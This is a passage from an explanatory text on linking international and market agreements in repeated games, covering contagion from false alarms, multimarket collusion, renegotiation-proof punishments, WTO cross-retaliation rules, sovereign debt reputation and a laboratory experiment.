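Without the rule, they would have a third option, to keep their trade agreement but drop the pollution limits. They would then get 868 each and the departing country would get 859, which is less than 907, so no country would leave. The tie-in rule removes the response that kept countries in the global deal.

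Conconi and Perroni tried 190 combinations of two of the model's parameters. The rule made a difference in 37 per cent of them, and in nine-tenths of those it stabilised a global deal that would otherwise have failed. These proportions are a poor guide to how often tie-ins would help in practice, because they depend on the range of parameters and on how countries bargain. In the first example, the rule becomes irrelevant if countries can make side payments. Conconi and Perroni conclude that tie-ins are better suited to environmental problems that are small compared with the gains from trade, and are more likely to hinder a deal on an issue as large as climate change.

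Conconi considers a rule against linkage, which forbids countries to use sanctions on one issue to enforce cooperation on another. The rule often weakens cooperation, because a country can leave a pollution agreement and keep its access to foreign markets. But it can also help if the remaining members couldn't sustain the pollution agreement without the threat of trade sanctions. A single departure would then end the agreement, so the country that left couldn't benefit from the others' pollution cuts.

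## How do linked agreements fail together?

Linkage can destroy a sound agreement even when nobody makes a mistake. In the running example, the easy agreement has enough slack at δ = 0.5 to sustain the hard one. At δ = 0.3, the loss from punishment in each agreement falls from 75 to about 32. That still exceeds the 9 points a party could gain by breaking the easy agreement, so the parties can keep the easy agreement but not the hard one.

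If the parties link the two agreements, a party that breaks both gains 90 and loses about 64. Each party then does best by breaking both, and the easy agreement collapses along with the hard one. The same happens at any δ between about 0.11 and 0.38.

| δ | Agreements that can hold separately | Agreements that can hold if linked |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.11** | Neither | Neither |
| **0.11 to 0.38** | Easy only | Neither |
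| **0.38 to 0.52** | Easy only | Both |
| **Above 0.52** | Both | Both |

Linking agreements can do harm, which Montez and colleagues point out a casual reader of the theory could miss. Sekiguchi (2015), in *Multimarket contact under demand fluctuations*, credits Bernheim and Whinston with showing that contact in several markets never hinders collusion. This is true because the firms can always treat each market separately. Linking does harm when the parties can't or won't separate the issues, for instance because a treaty obliges them to retaliate on both.

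The parties may also misjudge how patient they are, or become less patient later. A government that expects to lose the next election has less reason to care about the years after it. If δ falls from 0.4 to 0.35, a linked pair fails, while a separate easy agreement would survive until δ fell below 0.11. If the parties deal with the hard issue first in each period, the linked pair needs a δ of only 0.06.

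### False alarms

So far we have assumed that each party always knows whether the other cheated. In practice, a high pollution reading may come from a neighbour's factories or from a dry summer that left less water in the river.

Thomas studied this problem in the US Federal Trade Commission working paper that gave the example of fast and slow markets. In the model, two firms can't see each other's prices, and in some periods there are no customers, so a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether its rival undercut it or demand disappeared. If it always assumed that demand had disappeared, its rival could undercut it in every period without being punished. The firms therefore need occasional price wars to deter cheating, even though neither of them is cheating.

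These price wars are expensive. Suppose demand fails in one period out of ten, and each firm earns 1 in a good period if both keep prices high. If they could trust each other, each would earn an average of 0.9 per period. The best arrangement they can enforce gives each 0.8, so price wars cost each firm an average of 0.1 per period, as much as the failures in demand do.

Linkage can spread a false alarm to agreements that had nothing to do with it. Suppose each of two agreements has an independent 5 per cent chance per period of a false alarm that ends it for good. Unlinked, each lasts 20 periods on average. If an alarm in either agreement ends both, the chance of a breakdown is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent per period, and the pair lasts about 10 periods on average. Five agreements linked in this way last between 4 and 5 periods on average.

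Linking also rules out partial failure. The probability that at least one of the two agreements is still in force after 20 periods is 59 per cent if they are separate, but only 13 per cent if they are linked.

Contagion can still be worth accepting if one agreement couldn't exist without the link. The table below shows each party's expected total gain over mutual defection, with future points discounted, when the easy and hard agreements are subject to false alarms. It assumes that partners always notice a real breach and that any alarm is final.

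| δ | False alarms per period | Value if separate | Value if linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 5% in each | 143 (easy only) | 273 |
| **0.6** | 5% in each | 349 (both) | 327 |
| **0.9** | 5% in easy, 50% in hard | 517 (easy only) | 262 |

At δ = 0.5, linking nearly doubles the total because it makes the hard agreement possible. At δ = 0.6, each agreement can hold on its own, so linking only exposes each to the other's false alarms. In the last row, linking also makes the hard agreement possible, but alarms are so frequent that the parties lose more on the easy agreement than they gain on the hard one.

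*The risk of contagion from multimarket contact* (Thomas and Willig, 2006) analyses this trade-off. Montez and colleagues summarise its result as follows: contagion outweighs the benefits of linkage when actions in one of the games can be observed only very imperfectly. The parties may then prefer to keep the games separate if they can.

Thomas had found something similar for two markets, one with reliable demand and one where demand sometimes fails. If the firms can already sustain some collusion in the unreliable market, linking the two doesn't raise their profits, however much slack the reliable market has. The firms already fight just enough price wars to deter cheating, and moving some of them to the reliable market would only change where the firms lose money.

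If firms can't collude in the unreliable market on its own, linking it to the reliable one may help, but only if demand in the unreliable market fails no more than half the time. With a discount factor of δ = 0.8 and demand failing 60 per cent of the time, the firms could collude in both markets, as adding up the two incentive constraints suggests, but they would earn more by colluding only in the reliable one.

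### Why more agreements can mean better evidence

Contagion is so damaging in these examples because a single alarm ends all the linked agreements. The parties could instead wait for alarms in several agreements at once, which are much stronger evidence of cheating.

Suppose there are two copies of the easy agreement, in which a party gains 9 points by cheating, and a breach raises the chance of an alarm from 5 to 50 per cent. If the agreements are separate, the punishment after an alarm must be at least 9/0.45 = 20 points to deter cheating. False alarms trigger it 5 per cent of the time, so each party loses an average of 1 point per period in each agreement, or 2 in total.

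The parties could instead link the agreements and punish only when both alarms go off. Without cheating, this happens with a probability of 0.05², or 0.25 per cent. A party that breaks one agreement raises the probability to 2.5 per cent, so the punishment must take away at least 9/0.0225 = 400 points to deter it. This severe punishment is rarely triggered, so the average loss is again 1 point per period, now for both agreements together. The threat also deters a party from breaking both agreements, which would gain it 18 points but add 99 to its expected loss from punishment.

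Kobayashi and Ohta (2012), in *Optimal collusion under imperfect monitoring in multimarket contact*, study two firms that meet in any number of markets and see a good or bad signal in each. They prove that in the best symmetric arrangement, the total loss from poor monitoring is no larger than the loss in the single market where cheating is most tempting. With ten identical markets, the firms would therefore lose no more in total than with one.

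However, the parties must have enough to lose. If each agreement is worth 75 points per period, a punishment of 400 requires a discount factor δ of about 0.73. With three agreements and a triple alarm, the punishment rises to 8,000 and the required δ to about 0.97. Sekiguchi notes that Kobayashi and Ohta assume sufficiently patient firms.

In *Multimarket Contact, Imperfect Monitoring, and Implicit Collusion*, Matsushima (1998) relies on large numbers of markets instead of great patience. Firms that can't monitor each other perfectly can't achieve full collusion in a single market, but they can come close if they meet in enough markets, with hardly more patience than they would need under perfect monitoring. Part of the intuition is statistical. With 100 agreements and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, honest parties should expect about 5 alarms per period and will rarely see more than a dozen,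 while a party that cheated on everything would set off about 50.

Both sets of results can be true because they rest on different assumptions. The pessimistic examples have few agreements, at least one of which may be very noisy, and a rule that spreads any alarm in one agreement to the others. The optimistic results assume that the parties can choose the best response to the whole pattern of signals.

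That pattern is informative only if false alarms are largely independent. A recession could reduce demand in every market at once, and a drought could raise pollution readings on every river. If the two alarms in the example always went off together, a double alarm would be as common as a single one, so waiting for it would achieve nothing.

Monitoring can also be too accurate for linkage to help. Thomas found that if demand is very reliable in both markets, a firm can cheat in one and count on demand holding up in the other. In the example with two alarms, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent raises the necessary punishment from 400 to more than 1,800. The parties may be unable to inflict a punishment that large, in which case they would do better to respond to each alarm separately.

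Linkage can be valuable at moderate levels of noise. In one of Thomas's examples, demand fails 40 per cent of the time in market A and 10 per cent of the time in market B, with δ = 0.75. Each firm earns 1 from a good period of collusion in one market. If the firms treat the markets separately, each averages 0.8 from B and nothing from A. If they link the markets, each averages 0.9 from B and 0.2 from A. Under the link, they forgive a bad period in B alone but respond very harshly if both markets fail, so a firm that cheated in B would run a 40 per cent risk that A failed in the same period and triggered the harsh response. Better information would still be worth more than the link. If demand in A failed only 20 per cent of the time, each firm could earn 1.4 across the two markets without linking them, compared with 1.1 in the linked example.

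Linkage also depends on both parties seeing the same evidence. Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2015) explain in *How Is Cooperation/Collusion Sustained in Repeated Multimarket Contact with Observation Errors?* that firms with only private signals struggle to agree on when to start a punishment, where to apply it and when to end it. The trigger strategy that works with shared signals is then no longer stable.

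A follow-up paper, *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016), constructs a linked strategy that does work with private signals, but it beats separate treatment only when there are many markets. With two markets, signals that are right 90 per cent of the time, a temptation of 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the formulas give 0.79 per market for the linked strategy and 0.99 for separate treatment, where 1 is full cooperation.

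### When temptation varies

Several agreements can also help parties cope with temptations that change over time. Suppose future cooperation under an agreement is worth 100 to each party. A party that cheats gains 40 in a calm year and 120 in a tense year. The two kinds of year are equally likely, and both parties can see which kind they are in.

A single agreement can't deter cheating in a tense year, when a party gains 120 by cheating and future cooperation is worth only 100. The parties can instead agree to cooperate only in calm years. This halves the value of future cooperation to 50, which is still more than the 40 a party would gain by cheating in a calm year.

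If they link two such agreements and tension arises independently in each, they need to suspend only one agreement, and only when both are tense. Both are tense in a quarter of years, so the pair is worth 175. The largest temptation they face while cooperating on both is 160, when one agreement is calm and the other is tense. Each agreement operates seven-eighths of the time on average, up from half.

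An agreement on its own holds only if the value of future cooperation exceeds the largest temptation to break it. *Multilateral Interactions Improve Cooperation Under Random Fluctuations* (Li and Powell, 2018) shows that when enough independent agreements are linked, that value only has to exceed the average temptation, here 80. The parties suspend cooperation only in extreme years, which become rarer as more agreements are linked. Sekiguchi finds a similar effect for firms facing fluctuating demand. When demand is high in too many markets at once, the firms settle for less than full collusion, but with enough markets the total loss from doing so nearly disappears.

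Sekiguchi and the main model of Li and Powell assume that the parties can see each other's actions, so false alarms don't arise. Li and Powell extend their result to some contracts with hidden effort and noisy measures of performance. Both papers rely on independence across agreements. An election or a war could make a government want to abandon all its agreements in the same year, and then having many would not help.

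### Cooperation that outsiders do not want

Linkage can also succeed for the parties but harm everyone else. In Bernheim and Whinston's theory, firms use it to keep prices high. Isogai and Shen, in *Multiproduct firm's reputation and leniency program in multimarket collusion*, describe how firms can even use a policy against cartels to enforce them. Competition authorities often offer lenient treatment to firms that report their own cartels. If another member undercuts a large firm that belongs to cartels in several markets, the large firm can report that cartel as punishment and build a reputation that discourages cheating in its other cartels.

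Bendor, Bolte and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions across multiple games*, study the same problem inside organisations. Police officers' cooperation can be useful, as when they back each other up in danger, or harmful, as when they keep quiet about each other's bribes. The two are linked because an officer who reports a partner's bribe may get no help on the next dangerous call.

In the model, good and bad situations arise at random, at most one at a time. For each kind, p is the chance that it arises in a given period, c is what each member gains if everyone cooperates, and d is the extra gain from letting the others down. The team can cooperate in both kinds of situation if

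the larger of d(good) and d(bad) ≤ [p(good) × c(good) + p(bad) × c(bad)] × δ/(1 − δ).

Only the larger temptation matters, because a member can't cheat in both situations at once. Bendor and colleagues assume that the team settles on whatever arrangement is best for its members, so it will cooperate in both situations whenever it can.

A manager can weaken this cooperation by reshuffling teams, which has the same effect as lowering δ. The aim is to reshuffle enough to end the corruption but not the mutual aid. This is possible only if three conditions hold:

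- The temptation to let the others down is smaller in good situations than in bad ones.
- Good situations alone give members enough reason to cooperate in them.
- Good situations are common and valuable enough compared with bad ones. Formally, p(good) × c(good) divided by p(bad) × c(bad) must exceed d(good)/[d(bad) − d(good)].

For example, suppose good situations arise in 40 per cent of periods and bad ones in 20 per cent. Suppose also that cooperation is worth 1 in either, and that the temptation is 0.5 in good situations and 1 in bad ones. With δ = 0.8, a permanent team cooperates in everything, including corruption. If the manager breaks up the team with a probability between about 22 and 31 per cent each period, its members still back each other up but no longer cover for each other. At higher probabilities, they stop cooperating altogether.

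If any of the conditions fails, the manager has to accept some corruption or do without cooperation. Bendor and colleagues give an example in which cooperation is again worth 1 in either situation and δ = 0.6, but the temptation is 1 in good situations and 0.5 in bad ones. A team that handles only dangerous calls, where a good situation arises half the time, values its future cooperation at 0.75, which is too little to outweigh a temptation of 1. The expected proceeds of corruption can make its members willing to take the risk of backing each other up, but only if they also spend at least two-thirds of their time on work where a chance for corruption arises in three periods out of four.

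The model also suggests that some incentives are safer than others. A bonus for good teamwork makes the team's future more valuable, which can also help sustain corruption. A reward for whistleblowers raises the temptation to betray a partner only in bad situations, and the organisation doesn't have to pay it if nobody colludes. Separating the work can also help. If dangerous calls alone give teams enough reason to cooperate, the manager can keep the teams that handle them together and constantly reshuffle the teams that face bribery.

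### Limiting the damage

The simplest protection against false alarms is to make punishment temporary. In the running example at δ = 0.5, a cheater gains 90 and loses 150 under permanent punishment in both agreements. Suspending both for two periods reduces the loss to 112.5, which is still enough to deter cheating. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate in each agreement, the loss falls to about 95, which is just enough. Both agreements then run for about 10 periods on average, pause for two and restart, so they operate 84 per cent of the time.

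This leniency has a limit. A one-period suspension would impose a loss of only 75, which is too little to deter a violation, and as δ falls towards 0.38, even permanent punishment is barely enough. The parties who most need linkage to enforce an agreement therefore have the least room to shorten the punishment.

Punishment can also be proportionate, applying to only one of the agreements. Iwasaki and colleagues searched by computer through thousands of simple strategies for two markets with private signals. The most profitable stable strategy, which they call "locally cautioning", ignores a bad signal in only one market. After bad signals in both, a firm defects in one market but keeps cooperating in the other, and it returns to full cooperation once it sees a good signal there. In one comparison, this strategy earned 0.96 per market, where constant cooperation earns 1. Punishing in both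 markets earned 0.92, and treating the markets separately earned 0.74.

The mild response was enough because cheating gained a firm only 0.12 per market and because signals were noisy. With perfect signals, a firm could cheat in one market every period without ever triggering a punishment.

Donahue, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, show that a party can also be more lenient in one game if it is stricter in the other, as long as the weighted average is strict enough. They simulated a population that copied successful strategies in two games, where a player who cooperated gave up 1 so that the partner gained 5 in one game or 3 in the other. Linking the games raised cooperation from 74 to 87 per cent in the more valuable game and from 38 to 64 per cent in the other. The successful strategies became less cooperative in both games after a defection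 in either, but usually left some chance of forgiveness. People may not learn to do this as readily. Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025), in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, found that students cooperated less when they played two games at once.

The parties can also link only part of an agreement. At δ = 0.5 and with perfect monitoring, a tenth of the easy agreement has enough slack to cover the hard one's shortfall. If the easy agreement concerned tariffs, the parties could put a tenth of their trade at risk and protect the rest. False alarms make future cooperation less valuable, so with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent in each agreement, the parties would have to link a little over a third of the easy one. Most of it would still be safe from contagion. An agreement that is very hard to monitor is a poor candidate for any link because it would cause most of the false alarms.

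Investigating an alarm before retaliating addresses the problem more directly. If investigators clear four out of five false alarms and always confirm real breaches, the linked pair lasts about 50 periods on average, up from 10. But the delay helps a cheater. Suppose the investigation takes a full period and the victim keeps cooperating in the meantime. At δ = 0.5, a party that breaks both agreements gains 90 in each of two periods, worth 135 after discounting, and loses only 75 from the later punishment. Deterring this requires a δ of at least 0.61, which is more than the hard agreement needs alone when punishment is immediate.

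The parties can avoid this problem by suspending cooperation as soon as there is an alarm and restoring it if the investigation finds no breach. They then lose one period of cooperation to a false alarm that the investigators clear, and a cheater gains nothing extra from a real breach. If the parties investigate jointly, they also have the same evidence, so neither is likely to mistake the other's retaliation for a new breach.

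## Would anyone give up a healthy agreement to punish a breach elsewhere?

If the investigators confirm that one party broke the hard agreement, the link requires the victim to abandon the easy agreement too, although nobody has broken it and, at δ = 0.5, it could continue on its own. Carrying out the threat would make each party lose 75 points in every later period, so both would be better off if the victim relented.

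We have treated the threat as credible because neither party would go back to cooperating alone, but they could still talk and agree to go back together. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, imagine oil producers who have agreed to abandon their production limits for good if anyone exceeds them. One country exceeds its limit to pay for putting down a rebellion, and the others abandon theirs as promised. Later, its president points out that her country has already lost more than it gained, and that continuing would hurt everyone. The others have little reason not to restore the limits.

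If the parties foresee this conversation, the threat no longer deters cheating. A party that expects to keep the easy agreement whatever happens will cheat, because the gain of 81 exceeds the loss of 75.

### Punishments the victim wants to carry out

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, turned this objection into a formal test. They call an arrangement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never reaches a point where both parties would rather switch to another part of it. Grim trigger fails because, after a breach, both would rather act as if nobody had cheated. A punishment can pass only if it leaves at least one party, normally the victim, no worse off than if cooperation resumed.

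One way to achieve this is to punish the cheater by making it cooperate for a while even though the victim does not, after which both return to full cooperation. In a trade agreement, for example, the cheater would keep its tariffs low while the victim raised its own. Van Damme showed in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) that such punishments can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and Farrell and Maskin generalised the result in a short reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989).

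The table shows what each party gets per period from the easy and hard agreements together.

| | Cheater | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 270 | 270 |
| **Both suspend cooperation** | 120 | 120 |
| **Cheater does penance** | 90 | 360 |

A party that breaks both agreements gains 90. One period of penance then reduces its payoff by 180, or 90 when discounted at δ = 0.5, so a single period is just enough to deter cheating. A one-period suspension by both sides was too mild. The victim gains 90 from the penance, so it does not want to end it early.

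The cheater must also be willing to serve the penance. If it refuses, it gets 120 this period instead of 90 but still owes the penance in the next one. It gains 30 now and loses 90 in discounted terms, so it complies. Less patient parties need a longer penance. Two periods are enough at δ = 0.41, close to the 0.38 that the linked pair needs when the punishment is permanent breakdown.

In the prisoner's dilemma, any feasible outcome that both parties prefer to mutual defection can pass the test if the parties are patient enough. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (2019), Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's general proof and repaired the proof under slightly stricter conditions.

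A punishment that passes the test might still not survive real negotiations, because the parties might prefer a different arrangement. Farrell and Maskin also define a stricter test that compares an arrangement with other credible ones, but in some games nothing passes it. In 2014, Safronov and Strulovici's *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* still described modelling renegotiation satisfactorily as a longstanding challenge.

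### Choosing which agreement to put at risk

The best agreement to link is one where the victim loses little, or even gains, if it stops cooperating while the cheater continues to cooperate. Tariffs can meet this condition, since in Limão's model a country gains by raising its own tariff as long as its partner's stays low. A jointly run research station is a worse choice if it needs both countries' money, because a victim that stops paying loses the station and gets nothing in return.

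When interests are crossed, a punishment that the injured country wants to carry out can enforce the deal as well as permanent breakdown would. In the earlier example, country A abates pollution at a cost of 4, and B opens its market at a cost of 4, with each concession worth 10 to the other side. If A pollutes, B saves 4 per period by closing its market. A can make amends by abating for one period while the market stays closed, which leaves A with −4 and B with 10. This arrangement needs a δ of at least 0.4, the same as when the punishment was permanent breakdown.

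Penance is harder to arrange between firms that compete on price. Whatever price the victim charges, the punished firm can charge slightly less and take its customers, so it is hard to reward the victim without tempting the punished firm to cheat. Farrell and Maskin find that even very patient firms can collude fully only if each gets at least about 32 per cent of the joint profit. If the firms choose quantities instead of prices, a ninth of the profit each is enough. They also construct a game in which no cooperation survives renegotiation, because the punished party could always get at least as much as the punisher by cheating on the punishment.

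Rewarding the victim also gives each party a reason to accuse the other when the evidence is ambiguous. In the running example, a period of penance is worth 90 points to the victim. These models leave out this drawback because they assume that everyone sees who cheated.

### Domestic groups with a stake

A government that suspends an agreement also has to deal with the people at home who benefit from it. Lee (2023) describes a prominent theory that linkage helps governments conclude agreements by mobilising groups that would otherwise stay out of the debate. For instance, negotiators put several sectors into one trade package so that businesses that favour trade will counter industries that want protection.

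The same groups can make the agreement hard to suspend. If a government raises tariffs because its neighbour polluted a river, manufacturers that import parts will pay more, and exporters will worry about counter-retaliation. Producers that compete with imports will welcome the tariffs. The government will therefore find the threat easiest to carry out if these producers have more influence than the manufacturers and exporters, but in that case it may have struggled to get the trade agreement approved.

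Fear of the other side's response can be enough to prevent retaliation. Chisik and Onder (2017), in *Does Limited Punishment Limit the Scope for Cross-Retaliation?*, note that in 2004 the WTO authorised eight of its members to retaliate against the Byrd Amendment, a US law that paid anti-dumping duties to American producers. The European Community, Canada, Japan and Mexico retaliated, but Brazil, Chile and India were among those that held back to avoid retribution.

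### Why the WTO restricts retaliation across sectors

WTO rules also limit linkage directly. A government that wins a dispute should normally retaliate in the sector where the breach occurred, with all goods counting as one sector. It may retaliate in another sector only if retaliating in the same one would not be practicable or effective, and under another agreement, such as the one on intellectual property, only as a last resort. When Chisik and Onder wrote their paper, governments had asked to retaliate under another agreement nine times and received permission three times. Ecuador received it in the banana dispute, Antigua and Barbuda over US restrictions on internet gambling, and Brazil over US cotton subsidies.

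The rules seem to favour rich countries. A small country can rarely hurt a large one by taxing its goods, and might do better by ignoring its patents. Chisik and Onder nevertheless find an argument for the restriction. Their argument depends on another WTO rule, which limits retaliation to the harm done by the breach.

In a made-up example with two sectors, each country gets 10 per period from a sector if both keep tariffs low there and 6 if both raise them. If only one country raises its tariff, it gets 13 and the other gets 5. Raising a tariff therefore gains a country 3 if its partner's tariff in that sector is low, but only 1 if it is already high. Suppose one country raises its tariff in the first sector and the other responds with an equal increase.

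| Where the victim retaliates | Each country's total per period | Lowest δ that deters the breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Same sector** | 16 | 0.43 |
| **Other sector** | 18 | 0.60 |

After the breach, both countries prefer retaliation in the other sector, so the linked punishment is credible here. The victim gains more by raising a tariff where its partner's is still low, and the cheater keeps more of what it gained. But the punishment is too mild, because the cheater gains 3 once under either rule and then loses only 2 per period instead of 4.

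Chisik and Onder conclude that sufficiently patient countries would agree in advance to rule out retaliation in other sectors. Their result assumes that the countries and sectors are alike and that tariffs within a sector interact in the way described. It is of little help to a country like Antigua, whose retaliation in the same sector would have little effect, and the WTO's exceptions exist for such cases. The result also isn't evidence against linkage in general, because it depends on the rule that caps retaliation.

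### Is the threat real?

A government that would never sacrifice a healthy agreement can still threaten to do so. The other side often can't tell whether the threat is a bluff, because it doesn't know how much the government values the agreement or how much pressure the government would face at home.

This uncertainty matters more when the shortfall is larger. In the running example at δ = 0.5, a party considering a breach of the hard agreement is only 6 points short of being deterred, and it would lose 75 more if the link is real. It will hold back if it thinks there is at least an 8 per cent chance that the link is real. At δ = 0.4, the shortfall is 31 and the extra loss is 50, so it has to put that chance at 62 per cent or more.

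Offers of linkage can be as hard to interpret as threats. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) reviews research on whether linkage helps governments settle disputes that could lead to conflict. Adding a second issue can sometimes make possible a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. James Morrow's 1992 work on crisis bargaining, which Trager cites, suggests that a government may hesitate to propose such a deal because offering a concession on the second issue may make it appear unwilling to fight over the first. Its opponent may then demand more.

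### When partners withdraw out of prudence

A partner might withdraw because the breach has changed what it expects, rather than to punish, as we have assumed so far. Suppose an oil company is considering investing 100 in a country. It will get 130 back if the government honours its contract and nothing if the government seizes the wells. If the company thinks the government is 90 per cent likely to honour the contract, it expects to get back 117 and invests. If the government then defaults on its foreign loans and the company lowers its estimate to 60 per cent, it expects to get back only 78, so it avoids an expected loss of 22 by staying away.

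The company loses nothing, so the government can't win it back by pointing out that they are both losing. Promising to behave better won't help much either, because an untrustworthy government would make the same promise.

Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, used this idea to explain why governments repay foreign loans when no court can make them. Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff had argued in 1989 that the threat of losing future loans, the usual explanation, wasn't enough, because a government that defaults can still save. Suppose a government borrows 100 every second year for a project and owes 110 a year later. If it defaults, it can deposit 91 of the 110 with a foreign bank at 10 per cent interest and have 100 for the next project. It has 19 left to spend and never needs to borrow again. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lending to small countries must depend on direct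 sanctions.

Cole and Kehoe reply that this argument assumes a partial reputation, where a default affects only a government's standing with lenders. In their model, reputation is general. Lenders and investors think there is a small chance that the government is an honest type that hates to break any contract. An ordinary government has a reason to imitate that type, but breaking even one contract reveals that it is ordinary. Nobody will then lend to it or invest where it could seize the proceeds.

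Adding a second loan from a different country doesn't help, because it doubles both the gain and the loss from default, much as in the irrelevance result for identical markets. The government needs a relationship that it can't replace with savings, such as one with investors who risk their money every year, trusting it not to tax away their returns. If their trust is worth 20 a year to the government, eight years of it have a present value of about 117 at 10 per cent interest, which is more than the 110 the government would save by defaulting.

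Bulow and Rogoff considered a version of linkage in which default sets off a trade war. Cole and Kehoe object that such a model doesn't explain why lenders and trading partners would link debt and trade, since they could just as well coordinate on keeping them separate. In Cole and Kehoe's own model, the link comes from what a default reveals about the government. This requires people to think there could be a government that would hate to break either kind of contract. If people thought that even an honest government might care only about its debts, investors would learn nothing from a default.

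Cole and Kehoe's main example is Peru. When Alan García became president in 1985, he limited payments on the foreign debt to 10 per cent of exports, revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies and eventually nationalised one of the companies. Capital flight accelerated, even though lower debt payments should have reduced the government's need to seize other assets. In 1987 García announced a plan to nationalise banks and insurance companies. Cole and Kehoe infer that the earlier actions had damaged the government's reputation for respecting property in general. But loans, oil contracts and bank shares are all financial claims that a government short of money might want to seize, so Peru doesn't show that a default would make a government less trusted on, say, fisheries or arms control.

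### Do reputations cross from one issue to another?

Rose and Spiegel (2006), in *Non-Economic Engagement and International Exchange*, looked for a connection between two less closely related issues, environmental treaties and foreign investment. They expected treaties to help a country attract foreign money in two ways. The first is a reputation effect. Joining many treaties could show that a government is patient, because the costs come before the benefits, and a patient government is also more likely to repay its debts. The second is enforcement linkage. A creditor that shares treaties with the country could retaliate against a default by cooperating less on the environment.

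Researchers compared how much investors in one country held in assets in another from 2001 to 2003, covering up to 68 investing countries and 221 host countries. They counted how many of up to 464 environmental treaties each country had joined, and adjusted for distance, income, population, language and other influences on investment.

| Comparison | Host country's own treaties | Treaties shared with the investing country |
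|---|---|---|
| **Asset holdings** | Positive (0.013 per treaty) | Positive (0.032 per treaty) |
| **Asset holdings, adjusted for region** | Positive | No clear effect |
| **Trade in goods** | Positive | No clear effect |

The reputation effect is more robust than the linkage effect, but the size of both is a reason for caution. Rose and Spiegel interpret their coefficient of 0.032 as an increase of 0.03 per cent per shared treaty, which they call small but plausible. But their equation uses the logarithm of asset holdings, so the coefficient implies an increase of about 3 per cent. For an increase from 7 shared treaties to 54, they report holdings about 1.5 per cent larger, while the coefficient implies holdings about 4.5 times as large.

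Environmental treaties alone are unlikely to have such a large effect. Countries with stable governments probably both sign more treaties and attract more investment. Rose and Spiegel tried to address such problems by predicting treaty membership from each country's level of democracy and environmental record, and the estimates became even larger. But investors may care about democracy for reasons unrelated to treaties. The data also contain no actual defaults or punishments, and Rose and Spiegel leave open whether countries that default suffer retaliation in non-economic areas.

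Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007) covers three centuries of sovereign debt. He found little evidence that creditor governments enforced loans with gunboats or trade sanctions. Investors paid attention to how a government had treated its lenders and under what conditions. Cole and Kehoe also considered the case for sanctions weak, at least in the twentieth century, but concluded that repayment must depend on trust in other areas. Tomz's history suggests that a reputation among lenders can be enough to secure repayment, contrary to Bulow and Rogoff's argument.

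Downs and Jones doubt that governments have a single reputation. They argue that a breach should make partners more wary only of agreements that are vulnerable to the same changes in costs and that the government values no more than the one it broke. A recession might stop a country from repaying its loans without affecting its compliance with a pesticide treaty. A country that abandons a minor fishing treaty hasn't shown that it would abandon NATO.

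The second condition is a serious problem for enforcement linkage, which typically uses a valuable agreement to support a weaker one. In the running example, a breach of the hard agreement suggests that a party's δ is below 0.52. But the party would comply with the easy agreement at any δ above 0.11, so its partner has no reason to leave that agreement as a precaution. The partner would be leaving only to punish the breach, which brings back the problem of forgiveness.

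According to Downs and Jones, cases where a breach in one area damaged a country's reputation in every other area are "virtually nonexistent in the literature". They support this with examples and reasoning, not a systematic count, and such damage would be easy to miss if it meant that some agreements were never proposed. The legal scholar Rachel Brewster argues that reputation does less to promote compliance if a government's past actions are a poor guide to its future ones. This is plausible when a new government takes office with different aims.

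Downs and Jones also distinguish a loss of trust from a linked punishment by where a state withdraws its cooperation. A state that has lost trust in a partner withdraws where it fears being hurt, while one that wants to punish withdraws where the other side will suffer most. The United States at times threatened to oppose China's entry to the WTO over human rights, but it didn't also try to exclude China from environmental or arms agreements. Downs and Jones take this as a sign that the aim was coercion.

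New states may be an exception because they don't yet have a separate record in each area. Other countries are likely to test a new state with modest agreements before trusting it with important ones, so an early breach can lose it agreements worth far more than the one it broke. This gives new states a reason to comply even when an agreement is worth little to them, though this incentive weakens as they build a record.

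## Do people and firms link their dealings in practice?

The theory doesn't settle whether people carry out linked punishments, or whether the threat of one makes them cooperate more. Laferrière and colleagues tested both in the Lausanne experiment that supplied the payoffs for our running example. They had 436 students play the easy and hard games side by side. Some played both games with the same partner, while others had a different partner in each. Only students with the same partner in both games could use one to punish a breach in the other.

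### One partner or two

The students played about 100 rounds in a series of matches, and a computer randomly drew their partners for each match. After the first three rounds of a match, the chance of another round was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the session. In theory, having a single partner should matter only at 0.5, where the hard agreement holds only with the link. A thousand points were worth one Swiss franc, so a student who cheated a cooperative partner in the hard game gained about 8 centimes.

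A second experiment, with 128 other students and a δ of 0.5, tested the theory under more favorable conditions. The students played the hard game first in each round, which lowers the threshold for the linked pair from 0.38 to 0.06.

The cooperation rates below come from Laferrière's doctoral thesis, *Winner-Take-All Markets, Multigame Contact and Cooperation* (2022), which includes a late draft of the published article. The joint outcomes come from the working paper by Montez and colleagues. All figures are for δ = 0.5.

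| | Games at once, same partner | Games at once, different partners | Hard game first, same partner | Hard game first, different partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Students cooperating in the hard game** | 42% | 37% | 59% | 47% |
| **Students cooperating in the easy game** | 57% | 55% | 61% | 67% |
| **Both sides cooperate in both games** | 24% | 14% | 41% | 23% |
| **Both sides cooperate in one game only** | 18% | 33% | 10% | 37% |
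| **Both sides cooperate in neither game** | 58% | 53% | 49% | 40% |

When students played the games at the same time, those with a single partner cooperated slightly more in the hard game, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Cooperation across the two games didn't rise noticeably at any of the three continuation probabilities. Students with a single partner earned about 2 points more per round, a difference that could also be due to chance.

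Laferrière and colleagues found that students who played both games with one partner were more likely to reach full cooperation, but also more likely to end up with no working agreement. The chance that at least one of the two agreements worked was 47 per cent with separate partners and 42 per cent with a single partner. The pattern was similar at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.1, the effects were in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

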